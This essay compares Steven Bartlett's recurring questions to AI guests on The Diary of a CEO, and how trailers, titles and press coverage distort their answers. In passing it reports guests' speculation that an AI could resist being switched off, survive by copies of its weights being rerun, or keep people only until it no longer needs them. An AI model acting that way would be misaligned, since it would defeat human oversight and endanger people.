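# Steven Bartlett's recurring questions to AI guests on The Diary of a CEO

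## What does Bartlett ask his AI guests, and why?

Steven Bartlett, a British entrepreneur, hosts *The Diary of a CEO*, a podcast and YouTube show on a wide range of subjects in which one guest usually talks for around two hours. In March 2025 its Apple Podcasts page listed episodes with a doctor on the menopause, the chief executive of Snapchat and a trial lawyer on how to speak with confidence, as well as a debate about the economy. Artificial intelligence is a regular subject, and Bartlett has spent many hours interviewing people who warn about it.

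He is not an AI specialist. He writes on that page that he dropped out of university, started a social media marketing company at 18 and resigned as its chief executive at 27. He then co-founded another marketing company, Flight Story, and a software platform called thirdweb, and launched an investment fund for young European companies. He describes the podcast's aim as an "unfiltered journey" into the stories of influential people, experts and thinkers.

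To guests who come on mainly to discuss AI (AI guests, for short) he puts much the same four questions. The fear question is about the guest's own feelings, such as worry, guilt or hope. The children question asks what guests tell their own children, or would tell them. With the jobs question he wants to know which kinds of work will remain for people, and with the listener question what an ordinary person at home should do. Six interviews, published over three years, give enough material to compare:

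- Mo Gawdat, June 2023. Gawdat was chief business officer of Google X, Google's innovation arm, until 2018, and then wrote a book on AI called *Scary Smart*. The episode, The Diary of CEO's *Ex-Google Officer Finally Speaks Out On The Dangers Of AI!*, was already his third appearance on the show.
- Geoffrey Hinton, June 2025, in The Diary of CEO's *Godfather of AI* (2025). Hinton spent about fifty years on neural networks, the technique behind current AI, and won a Nobel Prize for that work.
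- Gawdat again, August 2025, in The Diary of CEO's *Ex-Google Exec (Mo Gawdat) on AI* (2025). A transcript of the same conversation circulates under part of its subtitle, *The Next 15 Years Will Be Hell Before We Get To Heaven!* (2025).
- Roman Yampolskiy, September 2025. Yampolskiy is a computer scientist at the University of Louisville who studies whether people can control advanced AI.
- Yoshua Bengio, December 2025. Bengio is a computer scientist in Montreal and, with Hinton, one of the founders of modern neural network research.
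- Gawdat once more, June 2026, in The Diary of CEO's *Tech Whistleblower* (2026).

It is hard to tell how many people hear these conversations. The Apple page showed 10,352 ratings in March 2025, averaging 4.5 out of 5, but most podcast listeners never rate the show. In 2023 Bartlett told viewers that 69% of the people who watched his channel had not subscribed, so subscriber numbers would also undercount the audience. In the same episode, Gawdat, who has his own podcast, guessed that Bartlett reached millions. Bartlett told Hinton that politicians, "some royal people" and founders of very large companies approach him to talk about the show.

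The questions depend on three terms. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is a system that can do most intellectual work about as well as people. Superintelligence is a system much better than people at nearly everything. Universal basic income is a regular payment from the state to everyone, whether or not they work.

The guests do not always keep to these meanings. In his first AI interview, in 2023, Gawdat described AGI as the moment when separate neural networks come together into one or more brains, each "massively more intelligent than humans", which is closer to superintelligence. According to the show's description of his June 2026 interview, he reveals that AGI has already arrived. That is a far larger claim under his 2023 definition than under the usual one.

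### The wording of the four questions

Bartlett fits each question to the guest and to the moment. His wording in the first of these Gawdat interviews and in the Hinton interview, two years apart, gives an idea of the range:

| Question | To Gawdat, June 2023 | To Hinton, June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Fear | "Why does it make you emotional?" | "How do you feel about your life's work?" |
| Children | Whether he would bring his late son, Ali, back into the world as it now is | "What would you tell your kids to do" |
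| Jobs | "who are the people that stand to lose the most?" | "So what remains?" |
| Listener | "What about the individual?" | "what should they be doing in their own lives?" |

Of Bartlett's recurring questions, the one about children varies most. Before he asked Mo Gawdat, he reminded the audience that the two had previously discussed the death of Gawdat's son, Ali. With Hinton, the question was about careers, and Bartlett asked it twice, in the middle of the interview and near the end.

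Bartlett also returned to the fear question with Hinton. After asking about Hinton's life's work, he asked how Hinton would feel if AI led to human extinction, and much later he asked whether Hinton was hopeful. When Hinton said he was agnostic, Bartlett suggested that a person lying in bed at night must lean one way or the other, as Bartlett himself did. In August 2025 he asked Gawdat the jobs question again, this time adding the standard rebuttal that technology will create new jobs.

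Software or third parties made the transcripts of these interviews. Some have no speaker labels, and where labels exist, they can be wrong. In the Diary of a CEO interview with Hinton, the labels wrongly switch speakers mid-sentence, and the worst error affects one of the four questions. While discussing careers, Bartlett played a clip in which Elon Musk is asked what he would tell his own children, and the transcript prints part of Musk's reply under Hinton's name. Hinton therefore appears to advise young people to follow their hearts and to say he has put "blood, sweat and tears" into building companies. The transcript also gets names wrong, giving the logician George Boole, Hinton's ancestor, as George Ball. Any line that sounds odd for its speaker needs checking against the recording.

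### Standing in for the listener

Early in the 2023 interview, Bartlett told Gawdat that he wanted the episode to be accessible to people at every level, so he was "going to be an idiot", though he immediately admitted to a basic understanding of many of the concepts. He then asked what artificial intelligence is, and later what the singularity is, "to someone that doesn't understand the concept". When Gawdat mentioned something without explaining it, Bartlett often explained it himself. He told listeners that Bard was Google's version of ChatGPT, and that the open letter Gawdat kept referring to was a call by Musk and others in the industry to pause AI development.

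Bartlett sometimes asks about things he already knows for the sake of listeners who might not. In June 2025 he suggested universal basic income to Hinton and explained it as "Give everybody money." Seven weeks later, in the August episode, he asked Gawdat, "What's UBI?" and then gave the definition himself a little further on.

The habit is useful when a guest strays from the question. Gawdat opened that interview by predicting a dystopia. When Bartlett asked what the word meant, Gawdat answered with his own acronym, FACE RIPS, which stands for things he expects to change, from freedom to power. Bartlett asked again, and Gawdat talked about circumstances that escalate beyond our control. Bartlett then read out a plain definition he had got from an AI: a terrible society where people live in fear or suffering, or under control.

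Bartlett also voices the listener's objections. The most persistent is that people could simply switch off a dangerous AI. In 2023 he told Gawdat that "we" would go down to OpenAI's headquarters and turn off the mains. When Gawdat began to argue, Bartlett explained that this was what "a lot of people" think. He introduced the idea to Hinton in much the same way, as something many people like to believe, and raised it with Yampolskiy three months later.

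The objection is fair, and neither Gawdat nor Hinton answered it directly. Gawdat said "Never", and argued that computer scientists had always promised to solve the problem of control later and could not hope to do so with machines a billion times smarter than they are. He assumed that such a machine could stop its owners from cutting the power, which is what the objector doubts.

Hinton used the question to explain why he thinks digital intelligence is superior to biological intelligence. A neural network stores what it has learned as numbers, the strengths of the connections between its artificial neurons. Identical copies can run on different computers, learn from different data and then average those numbers. This shares trillions of bits of information, while a spoken sentence carries perhaps a hundred. If someone destroys the hardware, anyone who has kept the numbers can run the same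 network on new machines. Unplugging one computer therefore does not get rid of the system, but this does not explain why people could not shut down every copy or decline to start a new one. Bartlett did not press either man on the question. With Gawdat he moved on to the security of bank accounts and phones, and with Hinton to how much a machine could know.

Bartlett also compared people facing a superintelligence to his French bulldog, Pablo, in his interviews with both Hinton and Yampolskiy. Hinton had just said that anyone who wants to know what life is like when you're not the most intelligent species should "ask a chicken". Bartlett replied that Pablo had no idea where he had gone that morning or what he did for a living. Hinton agreed that the gap between people and a superintelligence would be like the one between Pablo and Bartlett. Bartlett concluded that he was in Pablo's position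 and had to find a way to stop his owner from wiping him out.

The dog comparison shows how little the weaker party would understand, but it leaves out that people, unlike dogs, are building the stronger party. Hinton's next two comparisons come closer to reflecting that. In the first, a baby controls its more intelligent mother because evolution has made her unable to bear its crying. In the second, a tiger cub's keeper needs to be sure it will never want to kill anyone when it grows up.

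On business, Bartlett can draw on his own knowledge as an entrepreneur of how companies behave, and this produced his hardest challenges in the 2023 interview with Gawdat. When Gawdat proposed very high taxes on AI companies, Bartlett said that he would move to Dubai and build his AI there, and he mentioned friends who had already left for places that do not tax cryptocurrency. Gawdat conceded the point: "Did I ever say we have an answer to this?" When Gawdat wished for a pause, Bartlett played a rival media owner with shareholders to please, who would use the time to replace half his staff and then buy Gawdat's company. Bartlett challenged Gawdat much less on his claims about the machines themselves, such as that they are already sentient.

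### The reasons he gives

Bartlett came to AI late. When Gawdat first appeared on the show, while promoting *Scary Smart*, Bartlett asked his researchers to leave AI out and prepare questions about happiness, because he thought nobody really cared about AI. He recounted this in June 2023, admitting that he had taken the book for something like science fiction. By then ChatGPT had been out for half a year and, as he put it, a lot of people cared. By his own account, then, audience interest was one condition for covering AI.

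Bartlett gave a more urgent reason in the June 2023 episode of The Diary of a CEO, which he opened with a disclaimer, something he said he did not normally do. He said the episode was probably the most important he had ever recorded and might leave people uncomfortable, upset or sad. He said he was publishing it because he sincerely believed that avoiding the future "we might be heading towards" had to begin with a conversation. He then immediately asked people to subscribe, arguing that a bigger channel brings bigger guests. His open interest in growing the channel is compatible with wanting to start that conversation.

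Bartlett then asked Gawdat whether this was an emergency. "I don't like the word," Gawdat said. He preferred "urgency", because he feared that panic would lead to a repeat of what happened during COVID. The show still released the interview as *EMERGENCY EPISODE: Ex-Google Officer Finally Speaks Out On The Dangers Of AI!* (2023).

Later in the same conversation, Bartlett told Gawdat why he had asked about an emergency at the start. He had been reading *Harvard Business Review* and other material on why big companies fail to see new competitors coming. One of the first pieces of advice was to "stage a crisis", since people otherwise carry on as before until the threat is right in front of them. Bartlett did not think people would act until they felt that something was an emergency.

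Bartlett suggested the word "emergency" to Gawdat twice more, and the second time Gawdat accepted it. He said it was "beyond an emergency", though he still did not want to call it a panic. The title matches his last answer but not his first. Bartlett had introduced the word himself and said openly why he used it. The show also uses it for subjects other than AI, and billed its March 2025 debate about the economy as an "EMERGENCY DEBATE".

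A staged crisis may not work on a podcast audience. The advice was meant for companies, where the person who raises the alarm can usually also tell the staff what to do next, and Bartlett has no such authority over his listeners. He seemed aware of the difficulty. When Gawdat said that he did not want to cause panic, Bartlett replied that the same news moves some people to act and leaves others paralysed or panicking, and that he could not avoid this. At the end he told listeners who felt anxious or pessimistic to use that energy.

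Two years later, Bartlett gave Hinton a different reason. They had been discussing the character of people who run AI companies, and Bartlett had asked whether Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has a good moral compass. Bartlett then described a lunch in London with a billionaire friend who knows many of these people. The friend had told him that the head of one of the biggest AI companies privately expects a "dystopian world" in which people no longer work, and does not much care about the harm. Bartlett said he had since watched this man's interviews and decided that the man was lying to the public. He said this had haunted him and was "part of the reason" he has so many conversations about AI.

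Bartlett named neither the friend nor the executive, and nobody in the interview corroborated the story or had the chance to answer it. Hinton tried to work out whom he meant but had nothing to add. A remark passed on over lunch is very weak evidence of what any AI executive believes. It is better evidence of Bartlett's own thinking. In 2023 he had talked about waking up an audience that was not paying attention, but by 2025 he was explaining his interest in AI partly by his distrust of the people who build it.

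## What do guests say about their own fear and their children?

In his June 2025 interview on The Diary of a CEO, Geoffrey Hinton was reluctant to put odds on human extinction, saying it was very hard to estimate a probability between two views he considers extreme. Yann LeCun, an AI scientist and his former postdoc, thinks people will always control what they build. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, is confident that superintelligence will kill everyone, whoever builds it.

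Bartlett asked Hinton which of them he would bet on. "I simply don't know," Hinton said. He thought the truth lay somewhere in between, and said he often gives a 10 to 20% chance that AI will wipe us out. He called this estimate "just gut" and based it on the idea that people still make these systems and are "pretty ingenious", so enough research might produce AI that never wants to harm us.

Hinton "often" says this, so Bartlett's question brought out a number he already had. According to Fortune, Hinton has elsewhere called the same range a "wild guess", but there it was the chance that AI will "take over". That is different from extinction, since Hinton told Bartlett that an AI that took over would need people for a while to run the power stations. He also gave Bartlett no time limit. The figure conveys roughly how worried he is, but nobody could check it as a forecast.

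Bartlett had offered Mo Gawdat the same kind of bet two years earlier, in June 2023. Gawdat had predicted that by 2037 the two of them would be on an island, either hiding from the machines or relaxing because machines did all the work. Bartlett asked him to say honestly which it would be. Gawdat chose neither, and said they would be hiding from what people were doing with the machines. A moment later he protested, "man, you get me to say things I don't want to say." Both guests refused the choice Bartlett offered, but said more than they had before he asked.

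### From a number to a mood

Near the end of the interview, Bartlett asked Hinton for a closing message. Hinton said there was still a chance of developing AI that won't want to take over, and that people should put enormous resources into working out how. When Bartlett asked if he was hopeful, Hinton said, "I just don't know. I'm agnostic."

Bartlett then suggested that Hinton must lean one way when he gets into bed at night. Hinton said twice more that he didn't know, then added, "When I'm feeling slightly depressed, I think people are toast." When he is cheerful, he thinks we'll figure out a way.

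Hinton had given a number for the bet. When Bartlett followed up by asking which way he leaned, Hinton described two outlooks and linked each to how he happens to feel, not to any evidence. Bartlett therefore got neither a lean nor any new information about the likelihood of extinction.

Bartlett could have pressed harder by reminding Hinton that he had put the chance of extinction at 10 to 20%. That makes survival four to nine times as likely as extinction, which sounds more like cautious optimism than agnosticism. Perhaps Hinton doesn't take his gut figure very seriously. He may also have wanted more than survival before he would call himself hopeful. Neither man mentioned the number again, so the interview doesn't settle this.

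Other interviews help to separate what Hinton thinks from what Bartlett's questions drew out of him. Hinton said much the same in Stockholm six months earlier, according to the Nobel Prize's *Transcript from an interview with Geoffrey Hinton* (2024). He said that "we really don't know" what will happen once AI is more intelligent than people, and that this is a reason to do basic research now on how to stay in control. He also told the Financial Times, as Fortune reports, that the outcome may be "amazingly good" or "amazingly bad", and that people who claim to know are "just being silly".

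But in Stockholm, where nobody asked about his mood, Hinton also said that anyone who thinks AI will inevitably take over is "crazy", and so is anyone who thinks it will all be fine. When Bartlett asked him about bedtime, he said he sometimes thinks each of these things. He wasn't contradicting himself, because he presented them as passing moods. But someone who hears only the line about toast will come away with a view that Hinton rejects when asked for his considered opinion.

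Bartlett is not responsible for all of the emotion, however. Hinton had already offered his comparison with a tiger cub as the best way to understand the risk "emotionally" in the earlier Fortune article.

### Guilt and regret

When Bartlett asked Hinton how he felt about his life's work, Hinton replied that the danger "sort of takes the edge off it, doesn't it?" He mentioned the good that AI will do in healthcare and education, then worried about people who work in call centres, and said "it makes me sad". The transcript's punctuation leaves it unclear whether he meant those workers or his life's work, but he soon added that it was a bit sad that AI would not be purely a force for good.

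Hinton raised the subject of guilt himself, saying he did not feel "particularly guilty" about developing AI 40 years ago because nobody then had any idea that it would move this fast. Bartlett had already asked him at the start of the interview how he could have failed to foresee the danger. Hinton replied that neural networks 20 or 30 years ago were so primitive that worrying about them becoming smarter than people seemed silly.

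Hinton gave a different defence in December 2025, when Zhao (2025), in *Hinton Tells Me That Maternal Instincts Are Key to Preventing AI Takeover*, asked him whether his work may have helped push humanity into a dangerous future. He said that without him things might have been delayed by "a week or two", and added, "So I don't feel that guilty."

Hinton's two defences are compatible. His answer to Bartlett covers only the years before he understood the danger, while his answer to Zhao would excuse him even if he had understood it all along, provided that others would have done the same work almost as soon. Gawdat had criticised similar reasoning on Bartlett's show in 2023, when he said that J. Robert Oppenheimer went on building the atomic bomb because "If I don't, someone else will." The comparison is imperfect, because Hinton was looking back and not justifying a decision to continue. But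 his answer to Bartlett is the better defence, as it doesn't depend on a guess about what other researchers would have done.

Hinton answered one of Bartlett's questions about his feelings by describing what he would do. Bartlett asked him to imagine finding out, 30 or 50 years from now, that AI had led to human extinction. Hinton treated this as advance warning and said he would use it to get people to tell their governments to make companies spend more of their resources on safety.

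Hinton's answer about regret did depend on the interviewer. When the Nobel Prize interviewer asked what he could have done differently in his career, he said he wished he had been concerned about the existential threat sooner. Bartlett asked almost the same thing, and Hinton said he wished he had spent more time with his family. The setting probably explains much of the difference. The Nobel interviewer had just asked about scientists' responsibilities to society, whereas Bartlett had been talking about Hinton's relatives and asking for life advice. Bartlett's audience still heard something of the first regret, because Hinton had admitted early in that interview that he was slow to recognise some of the risks.

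### Hinton's children, and a warning about the transcript

Hinton gives his most personal answer right after the Elon Musk clip, which the transcript mislabels. The error matters more here than anywhere else in the interview because it attributes to Hinton a way of coping that he never described.

The clip comes from David Faber's May 2023 interview with Musk, and CNBC has published its own transcript. Faber says he struggles to advise a child of his who will soon start work, and asks what Musk tells his own children. Bartlett is therefore not the only interviewer to ask about children. Musk says they should follow their heart. He says he finds it dispiriting to think too hard about AI doing everything better than people, and that he needs "deliberate suspension of disbelief" to stay motivated.

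In the transcript of The Diary of a CEO, the clip of Musk runs from "When you think about advising your children" to "good to the rest of society". The show seems to have shortened the clip, as the transcript lacks a passage in which Musk asks how people would find meaning if AI could do their jobs better than they can. Quotations from the clip are best checked against the recording.

The error is easy to miss because what Hinton said next is fairly similar. He said that you can see the threat intellectually but it is very hard to come to terms with it emotionally, and that he hadn't managed to yet. This was his response to Musk, but with the labels as printed, it looks as if he is elaborating on his own method of staying motivated.

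Bartlett followed up by asking, "What do you mean by that?" Hinton said he had not come to terms with what superintelligence could do to his children's future. He was 77 and would be "out of here soon", but he did not like to think about what might lie ahead for his children and the other younger people in his life. Bartlett asked why, and Hinton answered, "Because it could be awful." When Bartlett asked in what way, Hinton talked about an AI that keeps people around only until it no longer needs them to run the power stations.

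These questions worked better than the one about bedtime. They did not suggest an answer, and they led Hinton from a vague statement about emotions to the people he is worried about, and then to what he thinks could happen to them. His last answer added little evidence, however. He said an AI could get rid of people in many ways, all of them nasty, but did not explain why it would.

People's actions can be a better guide than their words to how afraid they are. Hinton told Bartlett that cyberattacks are one of the few areas where fear has radically changed his behaviour. He thinks an attack could bring down a Canadian bank, so he has spread his and his children's money across three Canadian banks. He also backs up his laptop on a separate drive. Spreading the money gives his family a little protection if a bank fails. He mentioned no private precaution against superintelligence, only the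 need for a huge effort to find out whether people can develop it safely.

### Sleeping well, and getting emotional

By contrast, Roman Yampolskiy told Bartlett in September 2025 that he sleeps "really well", explaining that people set aside what they cannot change.

This explains how someone can live with a terrible prospect, but it has no bearing on how likely that prospect is. Someone who thinks AI is harmless and someone who thinks disaster is unavoidable might both sleep soundly. Equally, Hinton's unease doesn't show that the danger is greater than Yampolskiy believes. Listeners need arguments to judge whether a guest is right, though they may reasonably use the guest's feelings to judge sincerity.

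In 2023, Gawdat brought up his emotions on The Diary of a CEO before Bartlett asked about them. He compared the state of AI to the moment in the video game Tetris when a player misplaces a block and knows the game will soon be over, then said, "It even makes me emotional." He thought developers had broken three of their own rules by putting AI on the open internet, teaching it to code and letting other software agents work with it, all before they knew how to make sure it had people's interests in mind.

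Bartlett asked Gawdat why this made him emotional. He replied that "humanity's stupidity is affecting people who have not done anything wrong." He described an arms race in which every company writes code to beat the others, and said he felt compassion for people whose lives would change without their having a say.

Gawdat expressed anger and pity more than fear. He said he was not afraid of the machines, and even that he loved them. He put the chance of killer robots chasing people through the streets at zero. He also gave a figure of zero, at least for the next 50 to 100 years, for an AI that destroys people by accident or clears them away like pests, because he thought people would do something terrible with AI first. Hinton, by contrast, told Bartlett that he talks mainly about the risk of AI itself deciding it doesn't need people. Both men were upset about AI, but they did not describe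 the same fear.

### Should people wait to have children?

When Bartlett asked Yampolskiy about parenting, Yampolskiy advised living each day as if it were your last. This is old advice, and it would be just as sensible if AI had never existed. It doesn't cover what a parent should tell a child about AI.

Gawdat gave more specific advice about children in 2023, although Bartlett had only asked what an individual should do. Gawdat eventually said that AI was no more certain to threaten him than a car was to hit him when he left the building, and that uncertainty was a call to live. He said people without children should "maybe wait a couple of years", so that there would be a bit more certainty, and told those who already had children to "go kiss them, go live".

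Bartlett pointed out that this seemed at odds with calling the situation urgent. Gawdat replied that trying to wake people up didn't mean he had to be grumpy and afraid all the time. Bartlett then returned to the first half of the advice and repeated it as "maybe don't have kids right now", leaving out the time limit of a couple of years. Gawdat said he would definitely consider it. When Bartlett asked if he would seriously consider not having children, Gawdat put the time limit back, saying "Wait a couple of years."

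Bartlett asked whether AI was the reason for this advice. "It's bigger than artificial intelligence, Steven," Gawdat said. He also listed the economy, geopolitics and climate change, and called the combination a perfect storm. He asked whether people who really loved their children would want to expose them to all this. Later he softened the advice again, telling listeners to "make an informed decision" if they planned to have more children.

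Even in this mild form, Gawdat's advice doesn't fit his own forecast. A short wait makes sense if the situation is likely to become clearer soon, but he also told Bartlett that, unless people engaged with the problem, they would be in very unfamiliar territory until the end of the 2040s. A couple who followed his advice in June 2023 would have finished waiting by the summer of 2025. That August, he returned to the show and predicted about 15 more years of hell. By his reasoning, the couple should either have kept waiting, perhaps until it was too late to have children, or not have waited at all, a problem Bartlett didn't raise.

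Palmer's Euronews article *Hold off from having kids* made Gawdat's advice sound firmer. It quotes him as telling Bartlett that the risks are so bad that people should "hold off from having kids if you are yet to become a parent". That sentence is not in the transcript and reads like a summary of his argument placed in quotation marks. It omits his "maybe" and his time limit, and the article leaves out what he said to people who already have children.

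Palmer kept some of the context. The doubtful quotation mentions "all the other threats to humanity", and the article includes the perfect storm remark in nearly the same words as the transcript. But the article's opening presents the whole thing as a "terrifying warning about the dangers of AI", the narrower reading that Gawdat had corrected when Bartlett suggested it. Bartlett was also the first to drop the time limit, during the interview, although Gawdat was there to put it back.

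Palmer also reported that, before the interview, Bartlett had appointed Gawdat chief AI officer of his marketing company, Flight Story. Neither man mentions this in the transcript. Bartlett was interviewing a colleague, which listeners would have wanted to know when judging how hard he pressed Gawdat. The appointment is no reason to think that Gawdat was insincere about children or anything else.

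## Which jobs do guests say will survive, and what do the titles make of it?

Hinton told Bartlett that AI will "replace everybody" in mundane intellectual labour. He acknowledged that many bank tellers kept their jobs and did more interesting work after cash machines arrived. But he thinks AI is closer to the machines of the Industrial Revolution, which left nobody able to make a living digging ditches by hand. He argued that if a machine can do all routine mental work, it can also do most of the new jobs that people expect it to create.

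Hinton gave the example of his niece, who answers complaint letters sent to a health service. Each letter used to take her 25 minutes, according to the transcript from The Singju Post (2025). Now she scans the complaint into a chatbot, checks its reply and occasionally asks for changes, which takes five minutes. She can answer five times as many letters, so Hinton concluded that the service needs a fifth as many people to do her job.

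That only follows if the number of complaints stays about the same. If it rose fivefold, the service would need as many people as before. Hinton made this exception for healthcare. If doctors became five times as efficient, he said, we could all have five times as much healthcare for the same price, and there is almost no limit to how much people want. He thinks most jobs are more like his niece's than a doctor's, but he gave no evidence for this, and the size of his forecast depends on it.

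Hinton recommended plumbing because he expects it to be a long time before AI is as good as people at physical manipulation. He thought paralegals would not be needed for very long, and said he would be "terrified" if he worked in a call centre. He thought some kinds of creativity might last for a while, but that "nothing remains" once superintelligence arrives, which he guessed would take 10 to 20 years, or possibly 50.

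He had probably given this advice before. "People think I'm joking when I say that, but I'm not," he told Bartlett as they finished.

### How long do plumbers have?

Mo Gawdat agreed with Hinton about plumbers in August 2025, but only "for the next five to ten years". In the transcript from The Singju Post (2025), he says robots will need four or five years to become as good at manual work as AI already is at mental work, and that manufacturers will then need more time to build enough of them. A month later, Roman Yampolskiy expected robot plumbers around 2030.

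These differences matter to a school leaver considering a trade, which takes several years to learn. Someone who started in 2025 could have a long career if Hinton is right, but might qualify just as the robots arrive if Yampolskiy is right. Yampolskiy told Bartlett that retraining offers "no plan B", since a machine that can do every job can also do the one you retrain for.

Yampolskiy also spoke of 99% unemployment, the most extreme figure in these interviews. But he said that jobs that can be automated may not be in practice. Customers may prefer a person, for example, or a regulator may require one. The 99% figure is therefore closer to an upper limit on unemployment than a forecast.

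Gawdat expects the best people in any job to last for a while, such as a good architect who can tell a client that a pretty design wouldn't feel right for them. He also thinks work that depends on human connection will remain. As evidence that other work will disappear, he cited his matchmaking startup, Emma Love, which has a handful of people and "a lot of AIs" and which he said would once have needed 350 developers. But few founders could have afforded 350 developers for a matchmaking service. Without AI the company might never have existed, in which case AI didn't replace those developers.

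### Bartlett's objection, and his own job

Bartlett put the case for new jobs to Hinton once, briefly, but kept returning to it with Gawdat, at one point because it was what "a lot of people will be shouting". His first example was coal. He said people feared for the industry when steam power changed, but railways brought new uses for coal and the industry "exploded". He couldn't remember the name of this effect, the Jevons paradox. The economist William Stanley Jevons argued in 1865 that more efficient steam engines would increase the use of coal. Hinton's exception for healthcare relies on much the same mechanism.

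Gawdat asked Bartlett to name one job that an AI or robot couldn't do. Bartlett named his girlfriend's business running breathwork retreats for women, and predicted more demand for festivals and community events. Gawdat agreed, then asked how many such jobs there are compared with accounting jobs. Bartlett admitted there are far fewer. Gawdat then asked who buys the retreats. "People with probably accountants or something," Bartlett said, and Gawdat took this to mean people who earn money from their jobs. He argued that if they lose those jobs and live on a universal basic income, they can't ask the government for extra to pay for a breathwork class.

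This was Gawdat's best argument, because it applies even to work that no machine can do. It assumes that the gains from AI go to a few people who spend little of them on other people's services. Gawdat expects this, but the assumption is more about politics and ownership than about what AI can do.

"Name me one" is a weaker argument because, as Bartlett pointed out, people in earlier revolutions couldn't see the new jobs coming either. He could have cited his own career in social media marketing and podcasting, which nobody in 1980 would have predicted. Gawdat answered the historical argument by saying that machines replaced human strength last time and are replacing the brain this time, which is also Hinton's argument.

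Bartlett then illustrated the objection with his three assistants. He said AI agents might soon book his flights and arrange his meetings, but his dog was ill and he needed someone to work out what was wrong. His assistants, he argued, would keep their jobs and do different work. Gawdat didn't disagree, but asked whether Bartlett would need three of them or two. Gawdat had first called the idea of new jobs "Absolute crap," but when Bartlett asked if the others wouldn't find roles elsewhere, he answered much more modestly, "I don't know what those roles are."

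Hinton and Gawdat also discussed whether AI could replace Bartlett himself. Hinton thought Bartlett was still better at interviewing chief executives than GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023. But he said a model trained on every available interviewer, and especially on Bartlett, would probably become quite good, though not as good as Bartlett "for a while". Gawdat said flatly that podcasters would be replaced.

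Bartlett later gave a more careful answer himself. He thought AI might take over straight news and perhaps history, but that people would still want to hear how someone they admire dealt with a divorce. He acknowledged that he has an interest in believing this, and said his companies experiment with replacing him. Gawdat now expected a mix of AI and human podcasters. In both cases, he gave a milder forecast for a particular job than for jobs in general.

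### What the trailers do to the answers

Seconds into the opening trailer for the audio version of the Hinton interview, Bartlett asks what Hinton would say to people about their career prospects "in a world of superintelligence". Hinton answers, "Train to be a plumber." Bartlett asks, "Really?" Hinton says yes, and Bartlett says he will become a plumber.

The trailer appears to join three separate exchanges:

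- Bartlett asked about careers and superintelligence in the middle of the interview. Hinton talked about physical manipulation and said that "a good bet would be to be a plumber".
- A few minutes later, Bartlett asked which industries were most at risk. Hinton said plumbers were less at risk, and Bartlett said he was going to become one.
- More than half an hour after the first exchange, Bartlett asked what Hinton would tell his own children to do about job losses. Hinton said they had enough money, because he had worked at Google for ten years, and were "not typical". Bartlett asked what he would say if they didn't have money, and only then did Hinton advise training as a plumber.

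Hinton did recommend plumbing each time, but the trailer presents his advice for someone who needs an income as advice for everyone. It also presents plumbing as his answer for a world of superintelligence, in which he had said no jobs would remain. The trailer leaves out his reason for choosing plumbing, though anyone who keeps listening will hear it.

Bartlett later told Gawdat much the same story, but left out the question about money. He said that Hinton had advised him to train as a plumber, that he had thought Hinton was joking, and that Hinton "looked me dead in the eye" when Bartlett asked again.

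Another edit in the same trailer changes more, making Hinton's retirement from Google sound like a resignation in protest. Bartlett asks why he left, and Hinton replies that it was so he could talk freely at a conference. In the full interview, Hinton says he left mainly because he was 75 and wanted to retire, and that the conference explains only the precise timing. When Bartlett asks in the trailer what he wanted to talk about, Hinton answers, "how dangerous AI could be". His actual answer was "AI safety". The words about danger seem to come from the start of the interview, where he describes his present mission.

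The trailer for Yampolskiy's interview includes his 99% figure but omits his caveat that automation may not happen in practice. Without that caveat, the figure can sound like a prediction of how many people will be out of work rather than an estimate of what machines could do.

These comparisons rest on transcripts. The recordings might show viewers more clearly where one clip ends and the next begins.

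### Five jobs, or none

The show's titles and episode descriptions go further than its trailers, because whoever writes them doesn't have to use the guest's words.

| What the show promised | What the guest said |
|---|---|
| Hinton: "a real 20% chance" of human extinction | 10 to 20%, and "just gut" |
| Hinton: speaking out "got him SILENCED" | Google encouraged him to stay and work on AI safety, but he felt that employees of a big company censor themselves |
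| Hinton: "deep REGRET" for helping to create AI | "A bit sad", but not "particularly guilty" |
| Gawdat, August 2025: "Only These 5 Jobs Will Remain!" | Named five roles that will remain, but also expected other work to last |
| Gawdat, August 2025: "all jobs will be gone by 2037" | Gave no such date in the interview |
| Yampolskiy: the only five jobs that will remain | Gave no list of five |

The description of Hinton's interview gives only the upper end of his range. The claim that he was silenced is worse, because he told Bartlett that Google had said he could do whatever he liked on AI safety.

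Gawdat does give a loose list of five jobs in his interview. Just after admitting that he didn't know what the new roles would be, he said we should all be musicians, authors, artists, entertainers and comedians, and that "these are roles that will remain". But he had said earlier that he didn't have many more years of being able to write a book smarter than AI, so authors may not belong on the list. The show added the word "only", as Gawdat also expected plumbers, people who work with people and the best in each profession to last for some time.

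The Diary of a CEO put that title above a description saying that all jobs would be gone by 2037. Gawdat did predict a dystopia of 12 to 15 years, which would end in 2037 at the earliest. He also imagined a world in which robots do everything and "humans will have no jobs", but he didn't connect the two. The following month, for Yampolskiy's episode, the show again promised five surviving jobs, this time without a list.

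Fortune (2025) reported Gawdat's claim about new jobs two days after the episode came out. It quoted him as saying, "My belief is it is 100% crap," and went straight on to his remark that the best at any job will remain. The wording matches the transcript almost exactly, and Fortune kept his qualification that the best software developers would stay "for a while". But in the interview, he talked about the coal industry and breathwork retreats between the two remarks. The first remark also sounds more certain than Gawdat was, because Fortune left out the exchange just before it. Bartlett had asked how he could be so sure, and Gawdat had replied, "I am not sure about anything," and said it would be very arrogant to assume that he knew.

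### Who chooses the titles, and what critics say

Little is known about how the show chooses its titles. When Gawdat praised Bartlett for finding the right clips, Bartlett said he hadn't done the clipping. The same conversation can also have more than one title. Video Highlight's *Ex-Google Exec (WARNING)*, a summary of the August 2025 episode, gives a title that includes the 15 years of hell but not the five jobs. The show may test titles against each other or word them differently for audio and video.

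In late 2024, Cécile Simmons of the Institute of Strategic Dialogue, a think tank that studies disinformation, told the BBC that health content with "scary titles" does really well online because algorithms amplify it. Her comment appeared in *Steven Bartlett sharing harmful health misinformation in Diary of CEO podcast*, an investigation of the show's medical guests. Monthly views of Bartlett's YouTube channel had risen from nine million to 15 million since the show turned towards health, but the BBC didn't establish that titles were the cause.

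For its investigation, the BBC looked at 23 health episodes from April to November 2024 and picked 15 to check with four medical experts because they contained potentially harmful claims. It found an average of 14 harmful claims in each of the 15, including the claim that a ketogenic diet can treat cancer, and reported that Bartlett challenged them little or not at all. Because of how the BBC chose the episodes, the average doesn't describe the show as a whole.

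Flight Studio, Bartlett's production company, replied that it researches guests thoroughly and offers them "freedom of expression". It said the show presents a range of voices, not only those the team agrees with, and that the BBC had reviewed a "limited proportion" of nearly 400 guests. The Independent reports that the company also called the investigation "misleading". Bartlett gave his own defence at the end of one health episode, saying "the truth is usually somewhere in the middle".

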